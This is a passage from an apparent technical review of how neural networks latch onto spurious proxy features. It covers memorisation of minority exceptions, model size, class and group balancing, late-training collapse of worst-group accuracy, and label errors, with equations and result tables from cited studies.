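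Without the third number, the same kind of network can learn XOR from slightly more than *d* examples, up to logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that about this much data is not enough when the proxy is present. Their theorem also covers runs with very small starting weights and far larger batches. In these runs, the network trains on many times more data and still does not learn XOR, which they attribute to the small starting weights further slowing the learning of XOR.

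The condition on λ comes from Phase II. By the end of the run, the probability that the network gives to the answer opposite to the one the proxy indicates has fallen to about 1/log *d*. If the minority's share were larger than that, the proxy weight would already have begun to shrink. The limit is about 0.22 for *d* = 100 and 0.08 for a colour photograph 224 pixels square, where *d* is about 150,000. These values give a sense of scale but do not settle whether a particular λ is small enough, because the theorem describes a series of problems in which the minority becomes ever rarer as *d* grows. Phases Ia and Ib do not need this condition, so they also hold when λ stays constant.

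LaBonte and Muthukumar ran a simulation with *d* = 100 and λ = 0.1, using ten hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples. The phases appeared as the theory predicts. At the start, some proxy weights shrank to zero and changed direction. All the proxy weights then grew exponentially and dominated the other weights, and finally their growth slowed while the XOR weights stayed small. The network failed to learn XOR even though each batch contained about 500 exceptions to the proxy.

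### When the exceptions do not become rarer

Real datasets have a fixed share of exceptions, so the case of constant λ may matter more in practice. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for this case, but it is more encouraging. The proxy weight grows past its balance point and then shrinks, which weakens the suppression of XOR. In simulations with a large enough λ, several hidden units with small proxy weights began to learn XOR at around step 500, while other units kept large proxy weights. The part of the network that learned XOR grew with λ. At the larger values of λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although it still encoded the proxy.

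They also analyse an idealised network with a single representative unit. Starting from the balance point, its XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

In the linear model, the core weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) at the balance point, which is 0.095 when λ = 0.05. The full rate is 0.40 for a 10% minority, 0.091 for a 1% minority and 0.014 for a 0.1% minority. At any fixed share of exceptions, the XOR weight eventually overtakes the proxy weight, but it grows about 29 times more slowly with a 0.1% minority than with a 10% minority. A developer who stopped training when the average loss levelled off could easily stop too soon.

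The analysis leaves out the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins, and the researchers have not proved the result for a full network. The analysis and the main theorem also cover only one proxy and one core feature, with inputs restricted to +1 and −1.

Whether the network sees fresh data at every step also matters. A network that sees the same 56 waterbirds on land in every epoch can memorise them, which removes the remaining gradient before it has learned to recognise waterbirds on new backgrounds.

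### Proxies that networks learn slowly

Some proxies are harder to learn than the colour of a digit. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* compares two versions of SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes. In one version networks learn the spurious feature early, and in the other they learn it later because it varies more from image to image. The paper illustrates the difference with balls that are always white and balls that can be any colour.

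| Spurious feature in SpuCoSun | Average accuracy under ERM | Worst-group accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Learned early | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Learned later | 96.0% | 29.3% |

The later feature did slightly less damage, but the network still misclassified about 70% of the images in the worst group. A proxy can therefore cause a large failure even if the network learns it after the first few epochs. The later feature also made methods that infer groups from a network's behaviour during training less reliable.

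The comparison provides less evidence about whether networks always learn the proxy first, because its designers chose both spurious features so that networks would learn even the later one before the features that define the classes. Benchmarks are likely to favour fast proxies, because a dataset on which ordinary training learned the core feature first would give researchers little failure to study. We therefore cannot use benchmark results to estimate how often networks learn real-world proxies first.

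In the theory, the order of learning depends on how strong each feature is, how much it varies and how often the proxy is right, all of which can be measured. If the core feature is strong enough, the minority's loss falls from the start. But the proxy weight in the linear model still grows initially, at a rate of *s*(1 − 2λ)/2, which is positive for any proxy that is right more than half the time. A minority loss that never rises is therefore not evidence that the network has ignored the proxy.

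## How the loss reaches zero when exceptions are memorised

The linear model with two inputs eventually relied on its core input because the exceptions to the proxy kept adding to the loss, and only the core input could fit them. With real photographs, a network can fit the exceptions in many other ways. The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set differ in pose, lighting and the arrangement of leaves, and a large network can use such details to recognise each picture. The training loss then falls to nearly zero in every group, which leaves almost no training signal for learning what a waterbird looks like.

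Networks have more than enough capacity to memorise exceptions. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which networks perfectly fitted training sets with completely random labels. They argue that the damage to a network's performance on new data comes from combining a spurious correlation with memorisation, and that the correlation alone does not always ruin performance.

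### A linear model that can memorise

To separate the two effects, Bayat and colleagues study a linear classifier whose inputs have three parts:

$$x=(x_y,\;\gamma x_a,\;\epsilon)$$

The core feature $x_y$ is a number drawn from a distribution centred on the label *y*, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature $x_a$ is centred in the same way on the spurious attribute *a*, which equals *y* with probability ρ in training and one half at test time. The factor γ makes the spurious feature larger, so gradient descent learns it faster. The last part, ε, consists of *d* random numbers with variance σ² that differ from example to example and are unrelated to *y* and *a*. In a picture of a cow on grass, $x_y$ stands for the cow, $x_a$ for the grass and ε for irrelevant pixels.

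The simulation uses ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5. Without the random numbers, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and got almost all the majority examples right. It could then fit the minority only by giving more weight to the core feature, and it ended up classifying new examples from both groups perfectly. With the random numbers, training began the same way, but the classifier used them to fit the minority examples one by one. It reached zero training loss but still failed on new minority examples.

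The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples *n* grows. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength κ shrinks towards zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and ρ must exceed 0.501. The classifier's answer $\hat y$ then satisfies

$$\text{on training examples: } P(\hat y=y)\to1$$

$$\text{on new examples, if } \sigma\to0:\; P(\hat y=y)\to1$$

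$$\text{on new examples, if } \sigma>0:\; P(\hat y=a)\to1$$

The last line also requires σ to be bounded away from zero, *d* to be much larger than log *n*, and γ to be much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where *m* is the number of majority examples. In that case the classifier gets every training example right but classifies every new example by its spurious attribute. Its accuracy on new data is 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority. Its average accuracy would be 90% on a test set with the same proportions of majority and minority examples as the simulation's training set.

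The proof rests on how the margin of each example splits up. Write $w_c$ for the contribution of the core feature, $w_s$ for that of the spurious feature, and *M* for that of the random numbers:

$$\text{majority: } w_c+w_s+M_{\text{maj}}\qquad\text{minority: } w_c-w_s+M_{\text{min}}$$

Training forms the weights on the random numbers by adding multiples of the training examples' ε vectors, with larger multiples for examples the model fits less well. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so adding one example's vector raises that example's margin and barely changes the others. *M* is therefore about zero on a new example.

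The model classifies a minority training example correctly if $w_c+M_{\text{min}}$ exceeds $w_s$, but it classifies a new minority example correctly only if $w_c$ alone exceeds $w_s$. Without the random numbers, *M* is zero and the two conditions are the same, so perfect training accuracy guarantees that the core feature outweighs the proxy. With the random numbers, a large enough $M_{\text{min}}$ lets the model fit the training example even though the proxy still outweighs the core feature.

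### What memorisation costs

Whether training memorises the exceptions depends on how large the weights must be to do so. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin classifier. Among the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The next table shows this solution for 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are exceptions, with γ = 5. The figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the core and spurious features match *y* and *a* exactly and that the ε vectors are at right angles to each other. *S* is the squared length of an ε vector, about σ²*d*.

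| *S* | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Memorised part of a minority margin | Margin on training minority | Margin on new minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.00 | −0.28 |

In all three rows, every training example, majority or minority, has a margin of exactly 1. The three classifiers therefore have the same loss on each example, so no statistic computed from the training losses could distinguish them. Multiplying all the weights by ten would lower each loss to about 0.00005 without changing any prediction, so the third classifier would still get every new minority example wrong.

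When the ε vectors are long, the model can memorise an example with only a small weight, because a small weight on a long vector is enough to raise the margin. In this example the proxy outweighs the core feature once *S* exceeds about 474. If 200 of the 1,000 examples were exceptions, *S* would have to exceed about 1,143, since the model would have twice as many examples to memorise.

This calculation also suggests that the theorem needs a stronger condition than the one Bayat and colleagues state. They require *d* to be much larger than log *n*, but such a *d* could still be far smaller than the number of exceptions. The random numbers then could not fit all the exceptions, and perfect training accuracy would again depend on the core feature. The mechanism therefore requires a model with enough capacity to memorise every exception, as large networks trained on a few hundred exceptions usually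 have.

A network can also fail on the minority without memorising anything. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a network on XOR with fresh examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise, and it still followed the proxy. But its loss on the exceptions stayed high. Memorisation explains how a model can fail in the same way and still reach a training loss of zero.

### Signs of memorisation in a trained network

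Bayat and colleagues looked for this in a network trained on Waterbirds by measuring self-influence, the effect that a training example has on the model's prediction for that same example:

$$\text{self-influence}_i=p_{D}(y_i\mid x_i)-p_{D\setminus i}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset *D* assigns to the recorded label, and the second is the probability that a model trained without image *i* assigns to it. The difference is small if the other images are enough to teach the model how to classify image *i*, and large if the model gets it right only because it saw that image in training. Computing this directly would take one training run per image, so Bayat and colleagues used an approximation called TRAK, which needs only saved versions of the model.

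Under ERM, self-influence was higher for the minority groups than for the majority groups, as we would expect if the network classifies most images by background and memorises the rest. But some of the difference may come from label errors. The mislabelled meadowlarks and wood-pewees on land backgrounds count as waterbirds on land, and a network has to memorise their labels even if it recognises birds perfectly.

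Memorisation can be harmless in other settings. In a second experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained three regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, on targets with random errors. When the example-specific part of the input was small, the model learned the true function well and used that part only to fit the errors. When that part was ten times larger, the model learned the function only partially and memorised much of the rest. With no example-specific part, the model's predictions changed sharply to match every incorrect target, and it did badly on new data. All three models reached practically the same training loss, below $10^{-6}$, so again only new data could distinguish them.

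### Larger models and the worst group

If memorisation lets a model keep using the proxy, a model too small to memorise should do better on the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), five years before the theorem. An overparameterised model is larger than necessary to fit every training example.

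In their main experiments, they replaced ordinary ERM with a weighted loss, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that every group counted equally. On Waterbirds, this gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. For CelebA, they trained image networks, the widest 96 times as wide as the narrowest. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, combined its outputs into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those.

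On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. As the networks became wider, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the model with the lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, used 90 random features and had a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so a developer who chose by average error would have picked the models that did worst on the minority.

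The small models show that a pattern in the images works for both groups. A larger model could have learned it and memorised the few images that did not fit. The question is why training led to a different solution.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation. They tested this on 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each example had 100 noisy core inputs and 100 much less noisy spurious inputs. The average of the core inputs has a mean equal to the label *y* and a standard deviation of 1, so a rule based on its sign is wrong about 16% of the time, and a model using the core inputs would have to memorise around 476 examples. The spurious inputs reveal the attribute *a* almost perfectly, so a model using them would have to memorise only the 300 exceptions in the minority.

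These counts are rough, because a model may combine both kinds of input and may need to push up the margin of examples it already gets right. But they explain why two properties of the data matter so much:

- **The majority's share.** With equal groups, a model that followed the proxy would have to memorise 1,500 examples instead of 300. In the experiment, large models then had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. At a share of 90%, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the largest models levelled off at around 55%.
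- **The relative strength of the signals.** Sagawa and colleagues measured this by dividing the variance of the core inputs by that of the spurious inputs. The higher the ratio, the more the large models relied on the proxy. Small models did better than large ones only when it was at least 1.

When pure noise replaced the spurious inputs, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error, so size was harmful only when the model could use a proxy for the label.

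They also prove a version of this argument for linear models. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature can fit the data with squared weights that grow in proportion to the number of exceptions, while the squared weights of any classifier that uses only the core feature grow at least in proportion to the size of the whole dataset. When the exceptions are rare enough, the widest-margin classifier therefore has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The theorem requires exceptions to make up no more than one example in 2,001, compared with one in twenty in Waterbirds, so the simulations are a better guide to what happens at realistic proportions.

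The proxy has a different advantage in each theory. In the model of Bayat and colleagues, the core feature can be perfectly reliable, and training favours the proxy because it is larger. In the analysis of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, so using it means memorising part of the majority as well. They acknowledge that real data may differ, because the core feature may be accurate but harder to compute.

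### Why each group's training loss does not help

Once a network has fitted every Waterbirds training image, its training loss is close to zero in all four groups, whether it has learned to recognise birds or has memorised the exceptions. A developer who compares the groups' training losses at that point can't tell which has happened.

Training on the group losses has the same limitation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst-group loss on the training examples instead of the average loss. It needs group labels for the training examples but not for new ones. It stops a model from improving the average by accepting a high loss on a minority group. But if a model fits every training example, its worst-group loss is already almost zero, so it is nearly optimal for this objective too.

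When Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in their earlier paper, they obtained the following accuracies on the worst group:

| Group DRO | Waterbirds, training / test | CelebA, training / test | MultiNLI, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, trained to convergence | 100.0% / 76.9% | 100.0% / 41.1% | 99.0% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 97.5% / 84.6% | 93.4% / 86.7% | No gain |
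| Early stopping | 74.2% / 86.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% | 83.3% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO had the same test result as ERM on CelebA and was less than one point better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it was 17 points better, even though the model fitted every training image. Group DRO gives the minority more influence before the minority's loss reaches zero, which may have helped the network learn more about birds early in training.

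The larger gains came when the network was prevented from fitting the training data perfectly. For image networks, this meant either making the penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual or training for only a few epochs. Some training loss then remained, and the objective determined how that loss was distributed across groups. Under ERM with the same penalty, most of it came from the Waterbirds minority. Group DRO spread the loss more evenly but lowered average accuracy by roughly one to three points in most cases.

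Even then, a low training loss was a less reliable sign of high test accuracy in some groups than in others. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell between training and test data by 15.4 points in the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and by 1.0 point in the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group *g* and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. The added amount is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training continues to target the smallest group after its measured loss is low.

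Giving the minority a larger weight in the average loss has the same problem. In a small experiment with 100 points in two dimensions, Bayat and colleagues gave half the examples in one class a tenth of the usual weight. The classifier took a different path during training but approached the same widest-margin solution. The weights multiply the losses, so when every example can be fitted, the total can go to zero with any positive weights. Bayat and colleagues could change the solution by shifting the output for some examples by an amount that grew with the model's parameters, because this changes the margin those examples require.

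Removing majority examples also changes the solution that training reaches. In the model-size study, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest and trained with the ordinary average loss. This kept only 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA, but larger models then did better on both the average and the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best model trained on all the data with reweighting. In a balanced set the proxy is right for only half of the examples, so a model that followed it would have to memorise the other half.

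Balancing groups requires group labels. Fazla and Hashemi select examples without them, using separate estimates of how hard the core and spurious features are to learn. They report that training with ERM on a selected tenth of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than training on the full set.

### When larger models do better

The CelebA and Waterbirds results gave many people the impression that large models are worse for minority groups. Several later findings contradict this, partly because they compare models trained differently.

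Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models of many sizes with ordinary ERM until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Larger models never did appreciably worse on the worst-performing group. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Size made little difference among models trained from scratch.

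This is compatible with the earlier experiments. When Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary ERM, model size also made little difference to worst-group error, which was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Small models had an advantage only under the reweighted loss, which penalised them heavily for ignoring the minority. Under ERM, a small model can ignore the minority because it contributes so little to the average loss, and a large model can memorise it. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO when they are available.

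A model with a better worst-group score does not necessarily rely less on the proxy. It may be better at the task in every group. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but that the gap between the two accuracies stayed the same.

Theoretical results also depend on the setting. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds that, in a regression problem with two groups, increasing model size generally improves performance on the minority group or leaves it stable. It also proves that removing majority examples helps the minority group when the model is overparameterised, which agrees with the experiments on balanced subsets.

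LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy depends on class balancing. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, with and without adjusting the data so that each class appeared equally often, which requires no information about groups. With a suitable balancing method, larger models had worst-group accuracy up to 12 points higher among models that fitted all the training data, and up to 40 points higher among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models had similar or lower worst-group accuracy.

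Balancing also changed the results for the kind of networks Pham and colleagues had used. On Waterbirds, the benefit of larger networks became much clearer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

The results differed most between datasets once the models were large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that point, worst-group accuracy kept rising with model size on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, no model reached 100% training accuracy, and larger models did much better. LaBonte and colleagues have no full explanation, but they suggest that in the pretrained image models the core feature may be strong enough relative to the spurious one for larger models to keep improving, which would fit the theory of Sagawa and colleagues. If pretraining has already taught a network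 to tell birds apart, it can classify images by the bird with little memorisation, and a larger network is less likely to rely on the background.

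## Why subgroup accuracy can fall late in training

Balancing the classes often raises worst-group test accuracy, but with some balancing methods the gain disappears as training continues, even while the training loss keeps falling. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, noticed this drop on CelebA and CivilComments but did not explain it. A year later, LaBonte and colleagues traced it to how they had balanced the classes.

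### Three ways to balance classes

Images of people who are not blond outnumber images of blond people by 5.7 to one in CelebA. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one in CivilComments, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to one in Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways to correct these imbalances.

Before training, subsetting discards random examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws from the smaller class more often, so that batches contain equal numbers from each class on average. Upweighting keeps all the data and draws it as usual, but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's.

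Upsampling and upweighting give the same average gradient, apart from its overall scale. Subsetting gives the same average mix of groups as upsampling, because it discards examples at random within a class. The three methods should therefore lead to the same model with unlimited data, but with a finite dataset they differ in how many distinct examples they use and how often they repeat each one. Over 20 epochs of the usual length on CelebA, upsampling shows the network each image of a blond person about 67 times and every other image about 12 times.

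### The collapse on CelebA and CivilComments

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA. They also fine-tuned BERT Base, a language model, for 20 epochs on CivilComments. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and did not stop any run early. The training loss reached about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two datasets.

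LaBonte and colleagues report a "catastrophic collapse" in worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments under upsampling and upweighting. By the end of training, both methods did no better than plain ERM. Accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds under either method. Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA and had the best final worst-group accuracy there, 74.1%. The CelebA collapse also appeared in two other families of image networks, ResNet and Swin Transformer.

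The training loss does not show this. Blond men make up 2.9% of the examples drawn, so if the average loss on class-balanced batches is 0.001, then by the same arithmetic as for Waterbirds, training accuracy on that group is at least 95%, regardless of its test accuracy.

The CelebA runs used about three times the usual number of gradient steps, and upsampling did even worse than in the 2023 experiments. Developers who train for the usual time may therefore see a smaller drop.

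### Repeated exposure to a few examples

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA. Upsampling repeats the same 1,387 images of blond men, and upweighting increases each image's effect on the gradient. The network can then memorise these images.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar decline in a much simpler model. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, they trained a linear classifier on data with a core input, a proxy input four times as large, and 1,200 random-noise inputs. A rule using the core input alone would have made almost no mistakes. When they sampled every group equally often, the classifier did well on the worst group at first, but its accuracy there fell with further training.

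The linear model with two inputs of sizes *c* and *s* suggests how this can happen. Let $r_{\text{maj}}$ and $r_{\text{min}}$ be the average values of 1 − *q* on the majority and minority training examples, where *q* is the probability the model gives the recorded label. If the two groups have equal total weight, the margin on a new minority example changes at the rate

$$\tfrac12\big[c^2(r_{\text{maj}}+r_{\text{min}})-s^2(r_{\text{maj}}-r_{\text{min}})\big]$$

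At the start $r_{\text{maj}}$ and $r_{\text{min}}$ are equal, so the second term is zero and the margin grows. But the model trains on each minority example more often and can memorise it faster, so $r_{\text{min}}$ drops below $r_{\text{maj}}$. The majority examples then raise the proxy weight more than the minority examples lower it. With a proxy four times as large as the core input, the margin on new minority examples starts to shrink once $r_{\text{min}}$ is less than 88% of $r_{\text{maj}}$, even though the training loss keeps falling throughout.

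This calculation fits Bayat and colleagues' finding that weighting the examples changes the path of training but not the widest-margin solution it approaches. A balanced run could start out better than plain ERM and drift towards the same result. However, that drift may be too slow to explain what happens in real networks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network and found that it was still some way from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

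### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues used their explanation to design a remedy called mixture balancing, which they tested. They discard part of the larger class, leaving it, for example, three times the size of the smaller one, and then upsample the smaller class until the two are balanced. On CivilComments, with a 3:1 mixture, the model trains on each toxic comment three times as often as each harmless one, instead of almost eight times.

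This mixture had a final worst-group accuracy of 77.6% on CivilComments, higher than that of any of the three standard methods. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture reached 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling. On CelebA, mixture balancing greatly reduced the collapse, but subsetting did better.

These results support the explanation but do not prove it. Less repetition went with less collapse, and subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA with the same average mix of groups as upsampling. But discarding data also changes the size of the training set and the variety of examples in the larger class. A more direct test would vary the number of distinct blond men while keeping their share of the draws fixed. The number of repetitions also cannot be the whole cause. Over 100 epochs, upsampling shows the network each waterbird about 215 times, far more often than each blond person in CelebA, yet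 accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds.

### Why discarding data helps on CelebA and hurts on Waterbirds

Subsetting had the best result on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this difference to which class the small groups belong to. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of them. In Waterbirds, subsetting discards about 70% of the landbirds on water because they belong to the larger class.

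The next table gives the number of distinct training images in each small group and that group's share of the images the network processes during training, calculated from the group sizes.

| | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 184 (3.8%) | 56 (1.2%) | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| Upsampling | 184 (2.5%) | 56 (2.5%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |
| Subsetting | about 56 (2.5%) | 56 (2.5%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |

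Upsampling reduces the proportion of landbirds on water as much as subsetting does, though LaBonte and colleagues emphasise the reduction from subsetting. But upsampling keeps all 184 of these images, while subsetting keeps about 56. A 2:1 mixture would keep about 111, which may be part of why it did best on Waterbirds.

Subsetting also discards data from the majority groups. On CelebA, it removes more than 114,000 of the 138,503 images of people who are not blond, but roughly 12,000 images of men and 12,500 of women remain in that class. On Waterbirds, it leaves only 2,226 training images in total.

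### Balancing by group

Class balancing leaves most of the group imbalance in place, since blond women still outnumber blond men by more than 16 to one. A developer with group labels can apply the same three methods to groups instead. In 2025 Hill and colleagues did this using a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets, again with three seeds, and found similar collapses.

The table compares their results with a ratio calculated from the group sizes. The ratio is how many times as often upsampling draws a given example from the smallest group as one from the largest.

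| Dataset | Ratio of draws per example | Upsampling by group | Upweighting by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62 | No decline reported | Mild decline |
| CelebA | 52 | Collapse | Collapse |
| MultiNLI | 44 | No decline reported | Collapse |
| CivilComments | 12 | Collapse | Collapse |

If relative repetition alone caused the collapse, Waterbirds should have done worst and CivilComments best. The runs also differ in dataset size, model and length of training, so the table does not rule out repetition as a cause. But a developer could not use this ratio to predict which run will collapse.

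The MultiNLI result is also hard to explain. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting puts too much weight on noisy minority examples, but upsampling gives those examples just as much emphasis on average. The two methods may differ because they distribute that emphasis differently across training steps. With upweighting and batches of 32, about four batches in five would contain no example from the smallest MultiNLI group, and most of the others would contain a single one with a very large weight. Upsampling spreads the same emphasis over many smaller steps.

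Hill and colleagues also took networks that had finished training, replaced the final layer, and trained only the new layer on class-balanced examples that the network had not seen. An upweighted CelebA network that had done very badly on the worst group then came within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM result. The earlier layers must therefore still have contained usable information about hair colour, and much of the failure came from how the original final layer used it.

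In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the final layer on class-balanced held-out data gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on CivilComments, compared with 61.4% for class-balanced ERM trained on all the data. They called this kind of improvement a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues now attribute much of it to the starting point, because upsampling had already damaged the ERM model.

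### Telling a decline from a score that was always low

A low final worst-group accuracy does not show whether the model did better earlier in training. Plain ERM can end with a low score because the network relied on the proxy from the start. Upsampling and upweighting can end at the same level after doing better earlier, as *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) also describes. Only in the second case would an earlier version have been worth keeping. To find out which case applies, a developer has to save the model at intervals and score each version by group.

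Plain ERM does not always do badly. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy with it on CelebA, far above the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for a converged model. Idrissi's group tried 50 combinations of settings and chose both the settings and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the stopping point explains only some of the difference. On CivilComments, plain ERM reached only 61.3% with the same procedure.

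Small drops in subgroup accuracy may be noise. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so one changed prediction moves the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about three points. A drop of that size between two epochs is weak evidence of a real decline, but a steady fall across several epochs and seeds is more convincing.

The group with the lowest accuracy can also change during training. If worst-group accuracy falls, at least one group must have become less accurate. But a group can lose accuracy for many epochs before it becomes the worst one, and worst-group accuracy doesn't show that earlier decline. It is therefore better to plot every group's accuracy than only the minimum.

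### What early stopping recovers

If worst-group accuracy peaks and then falls, the simplest remedy is to keep the model from around the peak. LaBonte and colleagues say that well-tuned early stopping appears to mitigate the collapse. The 2023 paper lists results for class-balanced training with and without it:

| Worst-group accuracy | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
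| CelebA | 67.2% | 76.8% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The early-stopped scores are higher only on the two datasets where upsampling by class collapses. These scores come from earlier papers with different training setups, so the differences do not measure the effect of early stopping alone. The CelebA scores also vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 7.7 points, but the difference on CivilComments is much larger than the variation between runs.

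The stopping point can change which balancing method looks best. Idrissi and colleagues chose theirs carefully and got 82.9% on CelebA with upsampling by class and 79.9% with subsetting by class. They advised against subsetting by class. When LaBonte and colleagues trained to convergence, subsetting did better. For developers who have group labels, Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsetting by group first, partly because its performance stays stable in long runs.

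Training loss is no help in choosing when to stop training, because it is usually lowest at the end of the run, after subgroup accuracy has collapsed. Average test accuracy is not much more useful. Hill and colleagues found that it changed far less than worst-group accuracy during training. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the test images, so if accuracy on them fell from 80% to 40%, the average would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points.

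Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group test accuracy across the four datasets fell when they chose settings and epochs by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The drop was 13.1 points for upsampling by class, 17.2 points for upsampling by group, and 10.4 points for subsetting by group.

Without group labels, a developer can at least track accuracy on the worst class. In the CelebA example above, accuracy on blond people as a whole would drop by about 2.7 points, roughly seven times the drop in average accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found that selecting a balancing method by worst-class validation accuracy gave the same result as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, although they used it to choose between methods, not epochs.

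## When the labels themselves follow the proxy

In most of the experiments so far, nearly all the labels were correct, so better training could bring a network closer to the intended rule. If the labels are consistently wrong, better training makes the network reproduce those errors more closely.

### Random and systematic errors

Take a task with two classes, 0 and 1, and let *p* be the probability that the correct label for a given input is 1. Suppose that whoever records the labels makes a mistake with probability *e*, whichever class is correct. The probability that the recorded label is 1 is then

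$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The most accurate classifier picks whichever class has a probability above one half. If *e* is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2*e* is positive, and $\tilde p$ is on the same side of one half as *p*. The best classifier for the recorded labels is therefore also the best one for the correct labels. With random errors, though, the model needs more examples and its loss on new data cannot fall as far. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the average loss on new examples cannot go below 0.325, even if the model always identifies the correct class.

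The equation holds for each input separately, so *e* can differ between kinds of cases. If *e* is above 0.5 in a subgroup that the model can recognise, 1 − 2*e* is negative there, and the best classifier for the recorded labels gives the wrong answer throughout the subgroup. Training on more data labelled the same way only reinforces the reversed rule.

One-sided errors reduce accuracy at lower rates. Suppose the recorders mark a share *f* of a group's 1s as 0s but record its 0s correctly. Then $\tilde p=(1-f)\,p$, and the best classifier predicts 1 only if *p* exceeds 1/(2(1 − *f*)). With *f* = 0.2, that threshold is 0.625 instead of 0.5. With *f* above 0.5, the classifier never predicts 1 for anyone in the group, even when *p* = 1.

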